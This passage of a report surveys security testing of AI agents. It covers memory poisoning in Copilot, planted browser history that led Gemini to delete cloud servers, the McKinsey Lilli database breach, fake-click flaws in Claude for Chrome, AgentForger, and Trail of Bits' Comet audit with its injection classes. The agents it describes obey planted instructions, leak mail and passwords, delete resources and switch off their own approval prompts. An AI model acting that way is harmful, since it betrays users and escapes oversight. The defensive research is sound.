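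The problem appeared again in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works across a company's mail and documents. According to a summary of Rehberger's research by the developer news site daily.dev, a single attack could plant a memory that made Copilot send the attacker emails and passwords from any later conversation. Copilot saved memories automatically and kept no record of where they came from. Microsoft fixed the flaws in early 2026.

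An attacker can mislead an agent without access to the product's own memory. Zenity planted false entries in the browser history, which several agents consult to learn about their users. One click was enough to add the entries, and they stayed until the user cleared the history. The agents treated the history as a record of what the user had done. After reading such entries, Gemini deleted working servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private code project. The planted entries resemble the injected data that Choi and colleagues studied, but they last longer.

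*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a systematic study of attacks that plant instructions in an agent's memory, found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover them. A product may appear to resist a planted instruction but still have saved it, so a tester needs to check a second session before concluding that the attack failed.

### Whether agents have improved

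Eykholt and colleagues end their paper by asking whether agents have become safer since 2025. They examined the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw had many more protections than the two commercial products, including lists of who could give it orders, limits on its tools, isolated containers for running code, and scans of add-ons for malicious software.

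OpenClaw also had far more power, because it usually ran with all the user's rights on the computer, and its main session ran outside the containers by default. Eykholt and colleagues warn that a planted instruction could in theory get the agent to rewrite its own program and switch off its protections. They consider this a consequence of the product's design and say no single fix would remove it. The protections were also complicated enough that users could easily misconfigure them.

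This is weaker evidence than the two penetration tests. IBM studied OpenClaw's design and code but reports no attack of this kind on it, although Rehberger had demonstrated something similar on GitHub Copilot. IBM also did not retest the two commercial products. It argues that OpenClaw is representative because companies often copy or borrow from popular open-source agents, but that doesn't show whether any particular company has improved.

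Vendors have fixed many individual flaws, including those in ChatGPT's image rules, Claude Code's command list and Copilot's memory. These fixes can be narrow. After Zenity showed that Comet could read files on the user's computer, Perplexity blocked the agent's access to them, but Zenity got around the block twice. Google had known since February 2024 that Gemini followed instructions hidden in invisible characters, but Rehberger reported in December 2025 that Gemini 3 still did.

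Rehberger thinks this pattern reflects an industry habit. He describes it as the "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for organisations drifting away from their own safety rules because nothing has gone wrong yet. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that AI companies let unreliable output trigger serious actions, see that it usually goes well, and mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for security. Rehberger's 2026 paper adds that these companies increasingly pass the responsibility to users.

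The companies' own explanations are better evidence of carelessness than a long list of bugs, since careful companies have bugs too. The developers of the GitHub assistant that IBM tested treated a tag on a bug report as consent to anything, and Anthropic made auto mode the default while declining to call it a security guarantee. But many vendors quickly fixed the flaws Rehberger found, and three of the six companies Wiz contacted agreed that what it reported was a flaw and fixed it.

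Willison judges vendors less harshly for the flaws they left unfixed. He thinks fixing most of them would have made the product much less useful. If so, leaving them was a deliberate trade-off, but the users who bear the risk may not know about it.

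## Ordinary software flaws found around the model

Many of the faults that outside testers find in AI products are in the logins, databases, buttons and cloud accounts around the model, where programmers make the same mistakes as in any other software. BeyondMachines describes AI platforms and chatbots as "just web applications".

### Five familiar flaws

The cases published in 2026 mostly involve these faults:

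- A missing access check, where a server hands over data or carries out a request without establishing who is asking and what that person may see.
- SQL injection, the older database attack that prompt injection resembles.
- An exposed data store, where anyone who finds the right address can read what is kept there.
- An unverified request, where software treats a click or a link as the user's own decision although a script or a stranger produced it.
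- Excessive permissions, where a program has access it doesn't need.

An AI product can make ordinary software flaws more harmful. If a hotel's booking site has a missing access check, a stranger might see names and dates. The same mistake in a mail assistant could expose months of conversations in which users have explained their plans and worries. The assistant also has standing access to the user's mailbox and perhaps to a calendar and file storage, so one flaw can expose several accounts. Because the assistant can act, an attacker who controls it may be able to send messages as the user as well as read them.

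### The test of McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is an AI platform that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff, who use it to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, set an AI agent to attack it. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent started with a domain name and no login, and within two hours could read and write the entire production database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the test used $20 worth of tokens.

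The agent first found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, which are addresses where Lilli's servers accept requests. Twenty-two of them didn't require a login. One of these saved users' searches in the database. Its programmers had protected the search terms against SQL injection but not the names of the fields that held them, and the agent got into the database through those names. A missing access check also let it read individual employees' search histories.

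According to CodeWall, a widely used scanning program called ZAP missed the injection flaw, and McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing in more than two years. CodeWall sells an alternative to such scanners and doesn't explain how it knows what McKinsey's scanners had found. Still, the flaw was in an unusual place, and a program working through a fixed list of checks would plausibly miss it.

### What the agent could reach and what it took

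CodeWall says that 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages from McKinsey's research library were "accessible without authentication". It also says that its agent took only the minimum access needed to confirm each flaw and its extent. The two statements are compatible, because an agent can count the records in a database without retrieving them.

McKinsey (2026) replied on 11 March that it had confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The two accounts together support these answers:

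| Question | What the published accounts support |
|---|---|
| Could an outsider get into the database? | Yes. CodeWall describes how, and McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability |
| Did the agent retrieve any real data? | Yes, by CodeWall's account, including employee identifiers and search histories |
| Did it copy the 46.5 million messages? | CodeWall doesn't claim that it did |
| Did it open client information? | McKinsey found no evidence of this |
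| Did it change anything? | CodeWall reports that it could have, but not that it did |

McKinsey's statement covers client data but doesn't mention employee data, so it doesn't contradict CodeWall's report of reading search histories. It also can't rule out access that left no record, and McKinsey hasn't said which records the investigators had.

It is less clear whether the files were exposed. CodeWall wrote that the file names were sensitive in themselves and that there was a direct download address for anyone who knew where to look. According to ig.technology, McKinsey said that the files were stored separately and were never at risk. A database can list files that are kept elsewhere, so CodeWall's count of 728,000 may be a count of database entries. Neither company has published evidence that would show whether an outsider could have used the download addresses.

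Later retellings described access as theft. The consulting firm Milliman wrote that the agent had breached Lilli by "pulling out" the 46.5 million messages along with the credentials of 57,000 users. CodeWall did not claim to have extracted the messages or the credentials. It counted user accounts and did not report finding their passwords.

Unlike an ordinary company database, Lilli's also held the model's hidden instructions. CodeWall found 95 sets of model settings there. Someone with write access could have altered the instructions, without touching the program's code, so that Lilli gave consultants subtly wrong financial advice or stopped refusing certain requests. Companies can configure databases to record every change, so such an edit would not always go unlogged, as CodeWall claims. It may have gone unlogged in Lilli.

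The security company Promptfoo, whose analysis DHInsights cites, called this a conventional security failure. In its view, the failure affected more than usual because Lilli kept instructions, reference documents, model settings and users' histories behind the same system.

### A click that nobody made

Claude for Chrome, also called Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude work in accounts where the user is already logged in. Users often have other extensions installed, and many of those can run scripts on the pages the user visits.

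In late April 2026 the security firm LayerX found that Claude for Chrome accepted instructions from any script running on claude.ai, including scripts injected by other extensions. The software checked which site a request came from but not which script had sent it, so another extension could give Claude any prompt. The flaw became known as ClaudeBleed.

Anthropic responded in May by restricting outside requests to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) lists them: three practice tasks for new users, three that work with DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three that read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. A click on a particular button on claude.ai starts a task. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome didn't check. Manifold Security found that another extension could therefore fake the click and start any of the nine tasks.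 Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that Anthropic had restricted the tasks available to outsiders but not who could request them.

By default, the user still had to click an approval box before Claude read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran immediately, and Manifold raised the rating to 9.6.

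Manifold demonstrated the trigger by running a few lines of code on claude.ai, and the logs recorded the extension accepting a fake click. This is good evidence that a script could start Claude reading a user's mail, but not that the script could then obtain the mail. Malwarebytes also warned that a rogue extension could have Claude send email or copy private code projects. That warning fits LayerX's first description of ClaudeBleed better than it fits the nine tasks.

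Manifold also reported that Claude's side panel could start with its permission checks off, depending on the web address used to open it. Only the extension could create such an address, so an outsider would need to find another flaw before exploiting this one.

### Anthropic's response to Manifold

Manifold sent both reports on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both. It closed the click report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the other as informative, arguing that the extension turned off the checks only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended.

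The second decision is defensible, though always starting the panel with its checks on, as Manifold suggested, would be safer. The first is harder to defend. Closing a duplicate report is normal, but Anthropic had marked its internal ClaudeBleed report resolved before 9 June, and on 7 July Manifold found the relevant code unchanged after eight releases. The Hacker News confirmed this by unpacking the same version. Manifold had proposed a one-line fix. Anthropic may have wanted to fix the wider trust problem instead of one symptom, but it hadn't responded publicly as of 14 July, and outsiders couldn't tell whether "resolved" meant that a fix was coming.

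In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude's. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a more serious version of this problem in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to the Claude program on a computer. An extension that could control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, even if the extension was on a different machine signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features rely on the same design. His company, Forever Security, sells protection against this kind of risk.

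### Agent builders and a shopping assistant

Some AI products let customers build their own agents, and a flaw in the builder can affect every agent made with it. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes such a flaw, named AgentForger, in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents. An attacker could put instructions for ChatGPT's Agent Builder in an ordinary-looking ChatGPT link. When an employee clicked the link, the builder created an agent, connected it to the employee's accounts, switched off its approval prompts and set it to fetch new instructions from the attacker on a schedule. According to Zenity Labs, no new consent screen appeared because the employee had already authorised those accounts.

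SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* classes this as cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a link makes the victim's browser send a request the victim never intended. The website accepts the request because the victim is logged in. The Decoder points out that AgentForger went further than the classic attack's single forged request by creating an agent that kept working afterwards.

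AgentForger was partly a model problem too, because the Builder's model followed the instructions in the attacker's text. A model more resistant to such instructions might not have followed them. Within four days of Zenity's report on 4 June, OpenAI removed the part of the link that could carry instructions, rather than relying on the model to reject them.

Google's Dialogflow CX, which companies use to build customer-service chatbots, had a flaw that didn't involve the model. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker could use a feature meant for developers to add lasting malicious code to a chatbot, then copy its conversations or use it to trick customers. The attacker needed permission to edit one chatbot, so the risk came from insiders and stolen accounts. That permission gave more access than it should have, because chatbots in the same project shared the environment that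 ran the code. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports that someone who controlled one chatbot could in some cases interfere with the others.

Customers tell such chatbots about their insurance and bank accounts, and cannot tell when someone else has started writing the replies. Varonis found the flaw in November 2025, and Google patched it in June 2026. Google said it knew of no customers harmed, and Varonis found no sign that attackers had used the flaw.

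The same product had another, apparently separate, conventional flaw. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48647 · Google Cloud · Dialogflow Cx* (2026) lists a missing access check in a feature for importing chatbot instructions. Someone who already had certain roles could exploit the flaw to gain more privileges and perhaps take over the whole cloud project. Google fixed it in March 2026.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested Vertex AI, another Google platform for building agents. The team deployed an agent there and found that the Google-managed account behind it had more access than it needed by default. They used the agent to extract that account's credentials and act under its identity. Because they had built the agent to do this, the test measured how much damage a hostile or hijacked agent could do, not how easily an outsider could hijack one.

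Attackers can also combine several flaws into one attack. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reports that Rein Security found a chain of vulnerabilities in a major retailer's shopping assistant that could have let attackers bypass its security controls.

### Why the model's score says little

Anthropic has since taken Claude in Chrome out of beta. Its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that prompt injections written by professional testers succeeded in 3.8% of the attempts that reached Claude Opus 5 without extra safeguards. With the safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. These tests measured how Claude responds to hostile text in the content it reads, so they don't cover Manifold's fake click, which triggered a prompt written by Anthropic itself. Manifold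 got the same result whether the extension was running Opus, Sonnet or Fable.

Some accounts blur this distinction by classifying the fake click as indirect prompt injection, as Manifold itself did when it matched the flaw to a standard list of AI risks. That label could easily lead readers to assume that a model with a low injection rate would have resisted the fake click.

CodeWall's agent attacked Lilli's servers directly, so a perfect score in tests of the model would not have made the database any safer. Grok Build uploaded whole projects regardless of what its model read, so a perfect score would not have prevented that either.

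Safeguards around the model can still limit the damage from an ordinary flaw. In Claude for Chrome, the approval box required the user's consent before a fake click could lead the agent to read their mail. Anthropic has replaced many of those approvals with a classifier that checks whether each action matches what the user asked for. The classifier should catch an agent that strays from its task, but it may not help when the request itself is forged, because reading the user's mail would then match the request. Anthropic's results don't cover that case, and the company may since have fixed the click check.

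Programmers know how to fix ordinary software flaws, unlike prompt injection. A server either requires a login or it doesn't, so a tester can usually confirm a particular repair without hundreds of attempts. McKinsey closed all of Lilli's unprotected endpoints the day after CodeWall reported them, and CodeWall verified the fix.

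## Permission to test, reporting and retesting

Many reports of flaws in AI products go less smoothly than CodeWall's report on Lilli, because the maker can't reproduce the flaw, doesn't consider it a flaw, or fixes only part of it. Testers also need permission before they start.

### What a tester may do

Testers run the least risk when they own everything the test touches. For the mail assistant, a tester can open two accounts, fill them with invented messages, and send the planted email from one to the other. Anthropic's bounty rules, published in May 2026, forbid attacks on anyone else's account. OpenAI had a similar rule in July 2024, and told testers who came across other people's data to stop, report the flaw and delete any copies. Under rules like these, CodeWall's agent would have had to stop before it read McKinsey employees' search histories.

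In the United States, accessing a computer without authorisation can be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. The policy lowers the risk of prosecution, but it doesn't stop companies from suing and doesn't apply in other countries.

Companies can remove some of the remaining risk with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow their rules. In January 2026, the bounty platform HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne argues that an explicit promise is essential because the law is unclear. Under some privacy laws, for example, it is uncertain what counts as a reportable data breach, and a statement authorising the research may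 help distinguish a test from a breach. Extortion doesn't count as good faith, and HackerOne advises testers to ask first about anything borderline.

These promises have gaps. Anthropic reserves the right to decide whether a tester acted in good faith. A company also can't authorise tests of somebody else's systems, so a test of an assistant connected to Gmail may need to satisfy Google's rules too. For tests involving MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside services, OpenAI explicitly requires testers to comply with those services' terms. Planting text on a public website is a further problem because strangers' agents may read it.

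A company that promises not to sue testers may still close their accounts. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage independent safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. They wanted safety researchers to have the kind of protection that security researchers already had. OpenAI's 2024 rules provided some of this protection by extending the legal safe harbour to research on model behaviour, even though the company generally paid nothing for that research. The rules also overrode OpenAI's other agreements where they conflicted, which matters because ordinary terms of use may forbid what a tester needs to do.

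### When prompt injection earns a bounty

Google and OpenAI pay for prompt injection if it harms a victim, while Anthropic's rules are less clear.

| Company | Prompt injection that qualifies | What the rules exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive data without the user's approval | Jailbreaks and other problems with the content of replies |
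| OpenAI | Attacks by a third party that make a victim's agent do harm or leak data, at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact |
| Anthropic | The rules don't name it, but the company has accepted some reports | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations |

Google's October 2025 programme seems to exclude only prompt injections that affect what the model says. SecurityWeek reported that it excluded all prompt injections, but according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, Google's own examples include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Google (2023) took a similar position in its first rules, which accepted injections that the victim couldn't see and that changed the victim's account.

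OpenAI pays for reports of hijacked agents through its safety bounty rather than its security bounty, so a tester can be paid without OpenAI agreeing that the product has a security flaw.

Anthropic's bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code, and excludes "issues related to model content and responses". A hijacked agent doesn't fit clearly into either category, because the fault is in the model's response but the harm is to someone's account. The rules are more specific about Claude Code. Anthropic will probably close reports of approval prompt bypasses as duplicates while it works on a broader fix. It also holds users responsible if they let Claude Code edit files automatically and other software then runs those files.

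Brown and Jaycox (2024), two Google staff members, explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that Google excludes jailbreaks because they usually affect only the user's own session, duplicates are hard to identify, and a model may have infinitely many. The last two reasons also apply to prompt injection, since automated tools can reword one technique thousands of times. Only the first reason, which concerns who is harmed, justifies the exclusion.

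OpenAI's 50% threshold makes more sense as a limit on how long staff must spend trying to reproduce a report than as a measure of danger. An attacker who emails a thousand users an attack that works 10% of the time would still hijack about a hundred assistants.

### Getting a report accepted

Reproduction is difficult for the company as well as the tester. Brown and Jaycox write that even a clear report with a video may not be enough. When an attack fails for Google's staff, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the number of attempts *n* needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is:

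*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

To have at least a 95% chance of reproducing an attack, a company needs 5 attempts if the attack works half the time, 29 if it works 10% of the time, and 299 if it works 1% of the time. If a report gives the success rate and the number of attempts, the company can decide how long to keep trying.

The demonstration should prove the flaw without doing harm. Anthropic tells testers not to exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to prove it, and not to keep any data they collect. For the mail assistant, a tester could prove that private mail can leak by extracting a canary from their own mailbox, without exposing anyone's real mail.

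Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks for the type and severity of the flaw, its location, the steps to reproduce it, a proof of concept, and any plans to publish. Each report should cover one vulnerability. The company's 2026 bounty rules also allow it to close unvalidated reports from AI or automated scanners. Participants at a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which oversees the public list of vulnerabilities, complained of duplicates, false positives and hallucinated findings in such reports. Speakers asked for short reports with a working demonstration, tests and, where possible, a proposed fix.

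The company then judges severity, but its rating may have little to do with what it pays. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan hijacked agents that the three companies had connected to projects on GitHub. He planted text in places such as bug reports to make the agents give up passwords and keys. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens. When Guan confirmed that it could, the company raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, which is critical, and paid him $100.

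The small reward may reflect what Anthropic changed rather than how much harm the flaw could do. Anthropic's 2026 rules set a $100 reward for reports that lead it to update its documentation, and it updated a section on security considerations after Guan's report. GitHub first dismissed Guan's report on its Copilot agent as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500.

### Retesting a fix

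When a company announces a fix, testers learn what it meant to change, but they need to retest to find out whether the attack still works. Brave retested Comet a day after Perplexity's first fix and found the fix incomplete.

A tester can use the formula for reproducing an attack to work out how many failures in a row to look for after a fix. If the attack used to work 10% of the time, 20 failures in a row would still happen about 12% of the time even if the fix did nothing. The tester needs at least 29 to bring that chance below 5%. It also helps to reword the attack and check that the product still reads the planted content.

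An attack can also fail on a retest even though the company hasn't fixed the flaw. Brown and Jaycox warn that differences in a model's training can make an issue disappear and later reappear. A tester who finds the attack gone should therefore ask the company what it changed and test again after the next model update.

### Why AI flaws fit the CVE list badly

A CVE lets customers check whether their version of a product has a particular flaw. This works for AI products that people install. Claude Code's overly broad list of safe commands got a CVE, as did a later prompt-injection flaw that, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, could let attackers run code and steal passwords or keys.

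Hosted products fit the CVE programme less well. SpaceXAI stopped Grok Build's uploads with a change on its own servers, so customers had no update to install and no new version number to look for. The CVE Board, which oversees the programme, has planned a conference panel on cloud vulnerabilities and "no-action CVEs", where the customer has nothing to do. Such records can still be useful, because a customer may want to know that private data was at risk last month. OpenAI (2025) issues CVEs for its services as well as its products, but only for technical security flaws that outsiders report, so a hijack that only its safety bounty accepts may not qualify.

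A CVE record typically lists affected versions, but two people running the same version of an agent can get different results from the same attack. The agent's underlying model may also change without a change in version number.

Nearly every agent can mistake content for a command, and it isn't obvious whether each agent should get its own CVE for this design fault. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed draft guidance on when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get CVEs. The working group behind the draft emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly argues that when an attack copies a model through its answers, the model is working normally and the weakness is in the access controls around it.

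This approach makes sense for the mail assistant. The model's general tendency to obey planted text wouldn't get a CVE, but a tool that sends private mail without asking the user could, which would give the vendor something specific to fix.

Vendors have a lot of influence over CVE decisions. Many of the organisations that assign CVEs are vendors covering their own products, and each organisation states which flaws it covers. If none of them covers a public flaw, an authority of last resort may have to decide whether to assign a CVE, sometimes with incomplete information. A vendor can also dispute a CVE. Some members of the CVE Board would let a group with varied perspectives settle these disputes, while others prefer to show both sides in the record and let readers judge.

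Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wants AI companies more closely involved in the CVE programme. Their involvement should bring in expertise, but it could also give vendors more say over what counts as a flaw in their own products.

### When to publish

Vendors want time to fix flaws before attackers learn the details. Anthropic supports publication but asks testers to wait for its written confirmation, to prevent harm to customers and others. Its rules set no deadline of their own but refer testers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI aimed to authorise publication within 90 days of a report. Google asks for reasonable notice and pays only testers who give it time to fix the flaw, but Brown and Jaycox insist that "we buy bugs, not silence".

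Testers reply that a company under no public pressure may not fix a flaw. During the Month of AI Bugs, Rehberger published several flaws that vendors had left unfixed for months. Guan complained that, after paying him, none of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE for his findings. People running older versions might therefore never learn that they were exposed, and vulnerability scanners would have nothing to match.

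The vendors' argument for secrecy is strongest when a hosted product hasn't been fixed yet, because attackers can use the details immediately and customers can't repair the product themselves. But customers can still disconnect their mailbox, and they need to know about the risk to decide whether to do so. Once installed software has a fix, secrecy mostly harms users who haven't updated.

Leaving the publication date open works especially badly for prompt injection, since a complete fix may never come. A fixed deadline, with extensions for a vendor that shows progress, seems fairer than publishing immediately or letting the vendor veto publication. Testers can also publish the effect and affected versions first and hold back the attack text, but then other people can't check the finding.

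### What reaches the public record

Most reports never become public. By December 2024, Google had received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six had led to a change. The others may have been mistaken, duplicated, out of scope or impossible to reproduce.

Rewards affect where testers look. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports on AI products and over $400,000 in rewards. In October 2025, Google said it had paid just over $430,000 for reports of AI flaws since 2023, so most of that money probably came from the Tokyo event. Anthropic requires everyone in its separate bounty for model safety to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which limits what they can say publicly about the programme.

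Lists of AI incidents are also selective. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, part of a non-profit that publishes security guidance, issues regular round-ups of AI incidents and exploits. It describes the one for early 2026 as not exhaustive, and the next covered six selected cases. The lists also mix different kinds of event. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that the early 2026 round-up included a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Claude and ChatGPT as tools. Such a breach needn't involve a flaw in the AI products, so the lack of a CVE for it doesn't indicate a gap in the CVE system. The share of incidents with a CVE therefore doesn't measure how many AI flaws the CVE list misses.

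Comparing vendors by their number of CVEs is also unreliable. Speakers at the CVE Program's forum stressed that a CVE identifies a flaw but doesn't rank its importance, and that a growing number of CVEs partly reflects better reporting. A company that issues a CVE for every flaw will look worse than one that fixes flaws on its servers without disclosing them.

In August 2026 OWASP published a list of the main risks to applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, despite few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Real attacks may be rare, or victims and vendors may not notice or report them. Guan's case shows that serious flaws can go without a CVE or an advisory, but not how many attacks go unreported.

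## Comparison with threat modelling

A black-box tester needs a running product to attack. In threat modelling, an analyst studies the product's design to work out who might attack it, by what route and for what purpose. The analyst can do this before the code is written, and can include servers that outsiders never see. But the resulting list contains only possible attacks, and someone still has to test whether they work.

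### From a diagram to ranked threats

Trail of Bits (2025) describes its version of the process, TRAIL. The analysts first list the system's components. For the mail assistant, these include the app on the user's machine, the maker's servers, the language model, the mailbox, the memory and the web pages the assistant opens. They then draw the connections along which data or requests travel, such as the one that carries the text of an email to the model.

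Next they mark a trust boundary wherever a security control separates, or should separate, two components. Missing controls matter most. Strangers can write to the mailbox, so there should be a boundary between an email's text and the model's instructions, even if the maker never built a control there. Components that share the same boundaries form a trust zone.

The analysts also talk to the developers and write down assumptions that nobody had recorded. They then list the possible attackers and match each one to the connections that attacker could use, especially those that cross a boundary. Going through the combinations one by one makes it harder to overlook a route. For each worrying combination they write a scenario, and then they rank the scenarios by how much harm the attack would do and how hard it would be. For the mail assistant, part of the ranking might look like this:

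| Attacker | Connection | Scenario | Harm | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can email the user | Email text to the model | The text changes what the assistant does with the mailbox | High | Low |
| The owner of a web page | The assistant's requests to outside servers | A request carries private text to the owner | High | Medium |
| Another customer | The maker's server to stored memories | A missing check exposes someone else's notes | High | Unknown until someone checks the server |
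| A thief with the user's unlocked laptop | The app to the maker's servers | The thief reads mail through the assistant | High | High |

These ratings are judgements. An experienced analyst's guess that an attack is easy may be a good one, but nobody has tried the attack yet.

Trail of Bits offers a lightweight form of threat modelling that stops at describing scenarios. In 2023 it produced a lightweight threat model of Pacman, the program that installs software on the Arch Linux operating system. Pacman installs the highest-numbered version of a package in any of its sources, so someone who controlled one source could substitute a fake with a higher version number. The analysts could see this from the way Pacman chooses versions, without attacking anything.

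In the comprehensive version, the analysts investigate the scenarios further and recommend fixes. A 2022 review of Linkerd, which manages traffic between the parts of a cloud application, found that a web dashboard had no access controls. CodeWall's agent found the same kind of fault in McKinsey's Lilli from outside, so both approaches can find some of the same flaws.

### STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP list

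Analysts often use published lists so that they don't have to rely on memory. STRIDE, which Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* explains, is a list of six kinds of threat:

- **Spoofing**: claiming a false identity
- **Tampering**: changing data without permission
- **Repudiation**: doing something and then denying it
- **Information disclosure**: leaking sensitive data
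- **Denial of service**: crashing or overloading a system
- **Elevation of privilege**: gaining powers one shouldn't have

The analyst considers whether each threat applies to each element of the diagram. An email that poses as a colleague's would count as spoofing, and one that gets the assistant to use the user's permissions would count as elevation of privilege. STRIDE has no category for data that a program wrongly treats as a command, so an analyst who had never heard of prompt injection could easily miss it.

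ATLAS is more specific, cataloguing techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains it. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) describes it as a complement to ATT&CK, MITRE's broader catalogue of attacks. In May, MITRE (2026) reported adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies as it extended ATLAS to agents. MITRE (2026) had already used ATLAS to study attacks on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. It mapped each attack to the catalogue to look for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on, because defenders gain most by blocking those.

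*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a list of ten risks for agents: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, compromised components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust and rogue agents. The list is separate from OWASP's list for applications built on language models. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these "are not theoretical risks", but their announcement names a real incident for only six. Insecure messages and cascading failures are among the other four, and there is good reason to list them because a tester with one account and one agent would rarely come across either.

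### The audit of Comet

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser before launch. The firm did the work in April 2025 and described it in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026.

The analysts divided Comet into two main trust zones: the user's own machine, which held browser profiles, login cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which held the chat and agent sessions. They then looked at the assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the browsing history. These tools moved data between the zones, so an attacker who could influence the assistant might use them to take private data from the user's logged-in accounts or to act as the user.

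This told the testers where to attack but not what text would work. They wrote hostile web pages and had Comet summarise them, and found four classes of injection that worked:

| Class | What the page's text posed as |
|---|---|
| Summarisation instructions | Directions for summarising the page |
| Fake security mechanism | A check that the assistant had to complete |
| Fake system instructions | Text with the authority of the assistant's own instructions |
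| Fake user request | A message from the user |

Trail of Bits built five demonstrations from these classes. In each one, the user asked only for a summary, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

One of the five contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the text as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits concluded that the attack needed the mistakes, but it doesn't report how many times it ran each version, so chance may have played a part. If the effect is real, one guess is that the corrected text looked more like attacks used in the model's training. Nobody could have predicted the result from a diagram of Comet. Testers could also miss a weakness like this, because one who made no spelling mistakes would have recorded that Comet resisted the attack.

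The audit is good evidence that the threat model pointed to a real weakness, but weaker evidence that the testers needed the threat model to find it, since no second team tried without one. Brave found a closely related attack three months later by examining the browser from outside. Trail of Bits sells threat modelling, so it has a reason to credit the method.

### What Brave's later finding implies

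Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Yet in July 2025, Brave got the released browser to follow instructions on a web page and reveal a login code from the user's Gmail.

Trail of Bits had demonstrated the same kind of attack in April, so Brave's finding doesn't show that the firm missed the problem. It also doesn't show that the five original demonstrations still worked, because Brave wrote its own text and got the data out through a public Reddit comment instead of a private server. Polley's statement may be true of the specific attacks that Trail of Bits reported.

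Brave did show that Perplexity's changes after the audit had not stopped this whole class of attack. The company may have blocked the particular techniques without fixing Comet's underlying confusion of web page text with user instructions, or a later version of Comet may have reopened a gap. Brave's test doesn't show which happened. Either way, a customer needs to know what the maker did about the audit's findings.

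Trail of Bits published its account ten months after the audit, so Comet's first users couldn't have read it when deciding whether to give the assistant access to their email. Brave published within a month of finding the flaw.

### A finer map of browser agents

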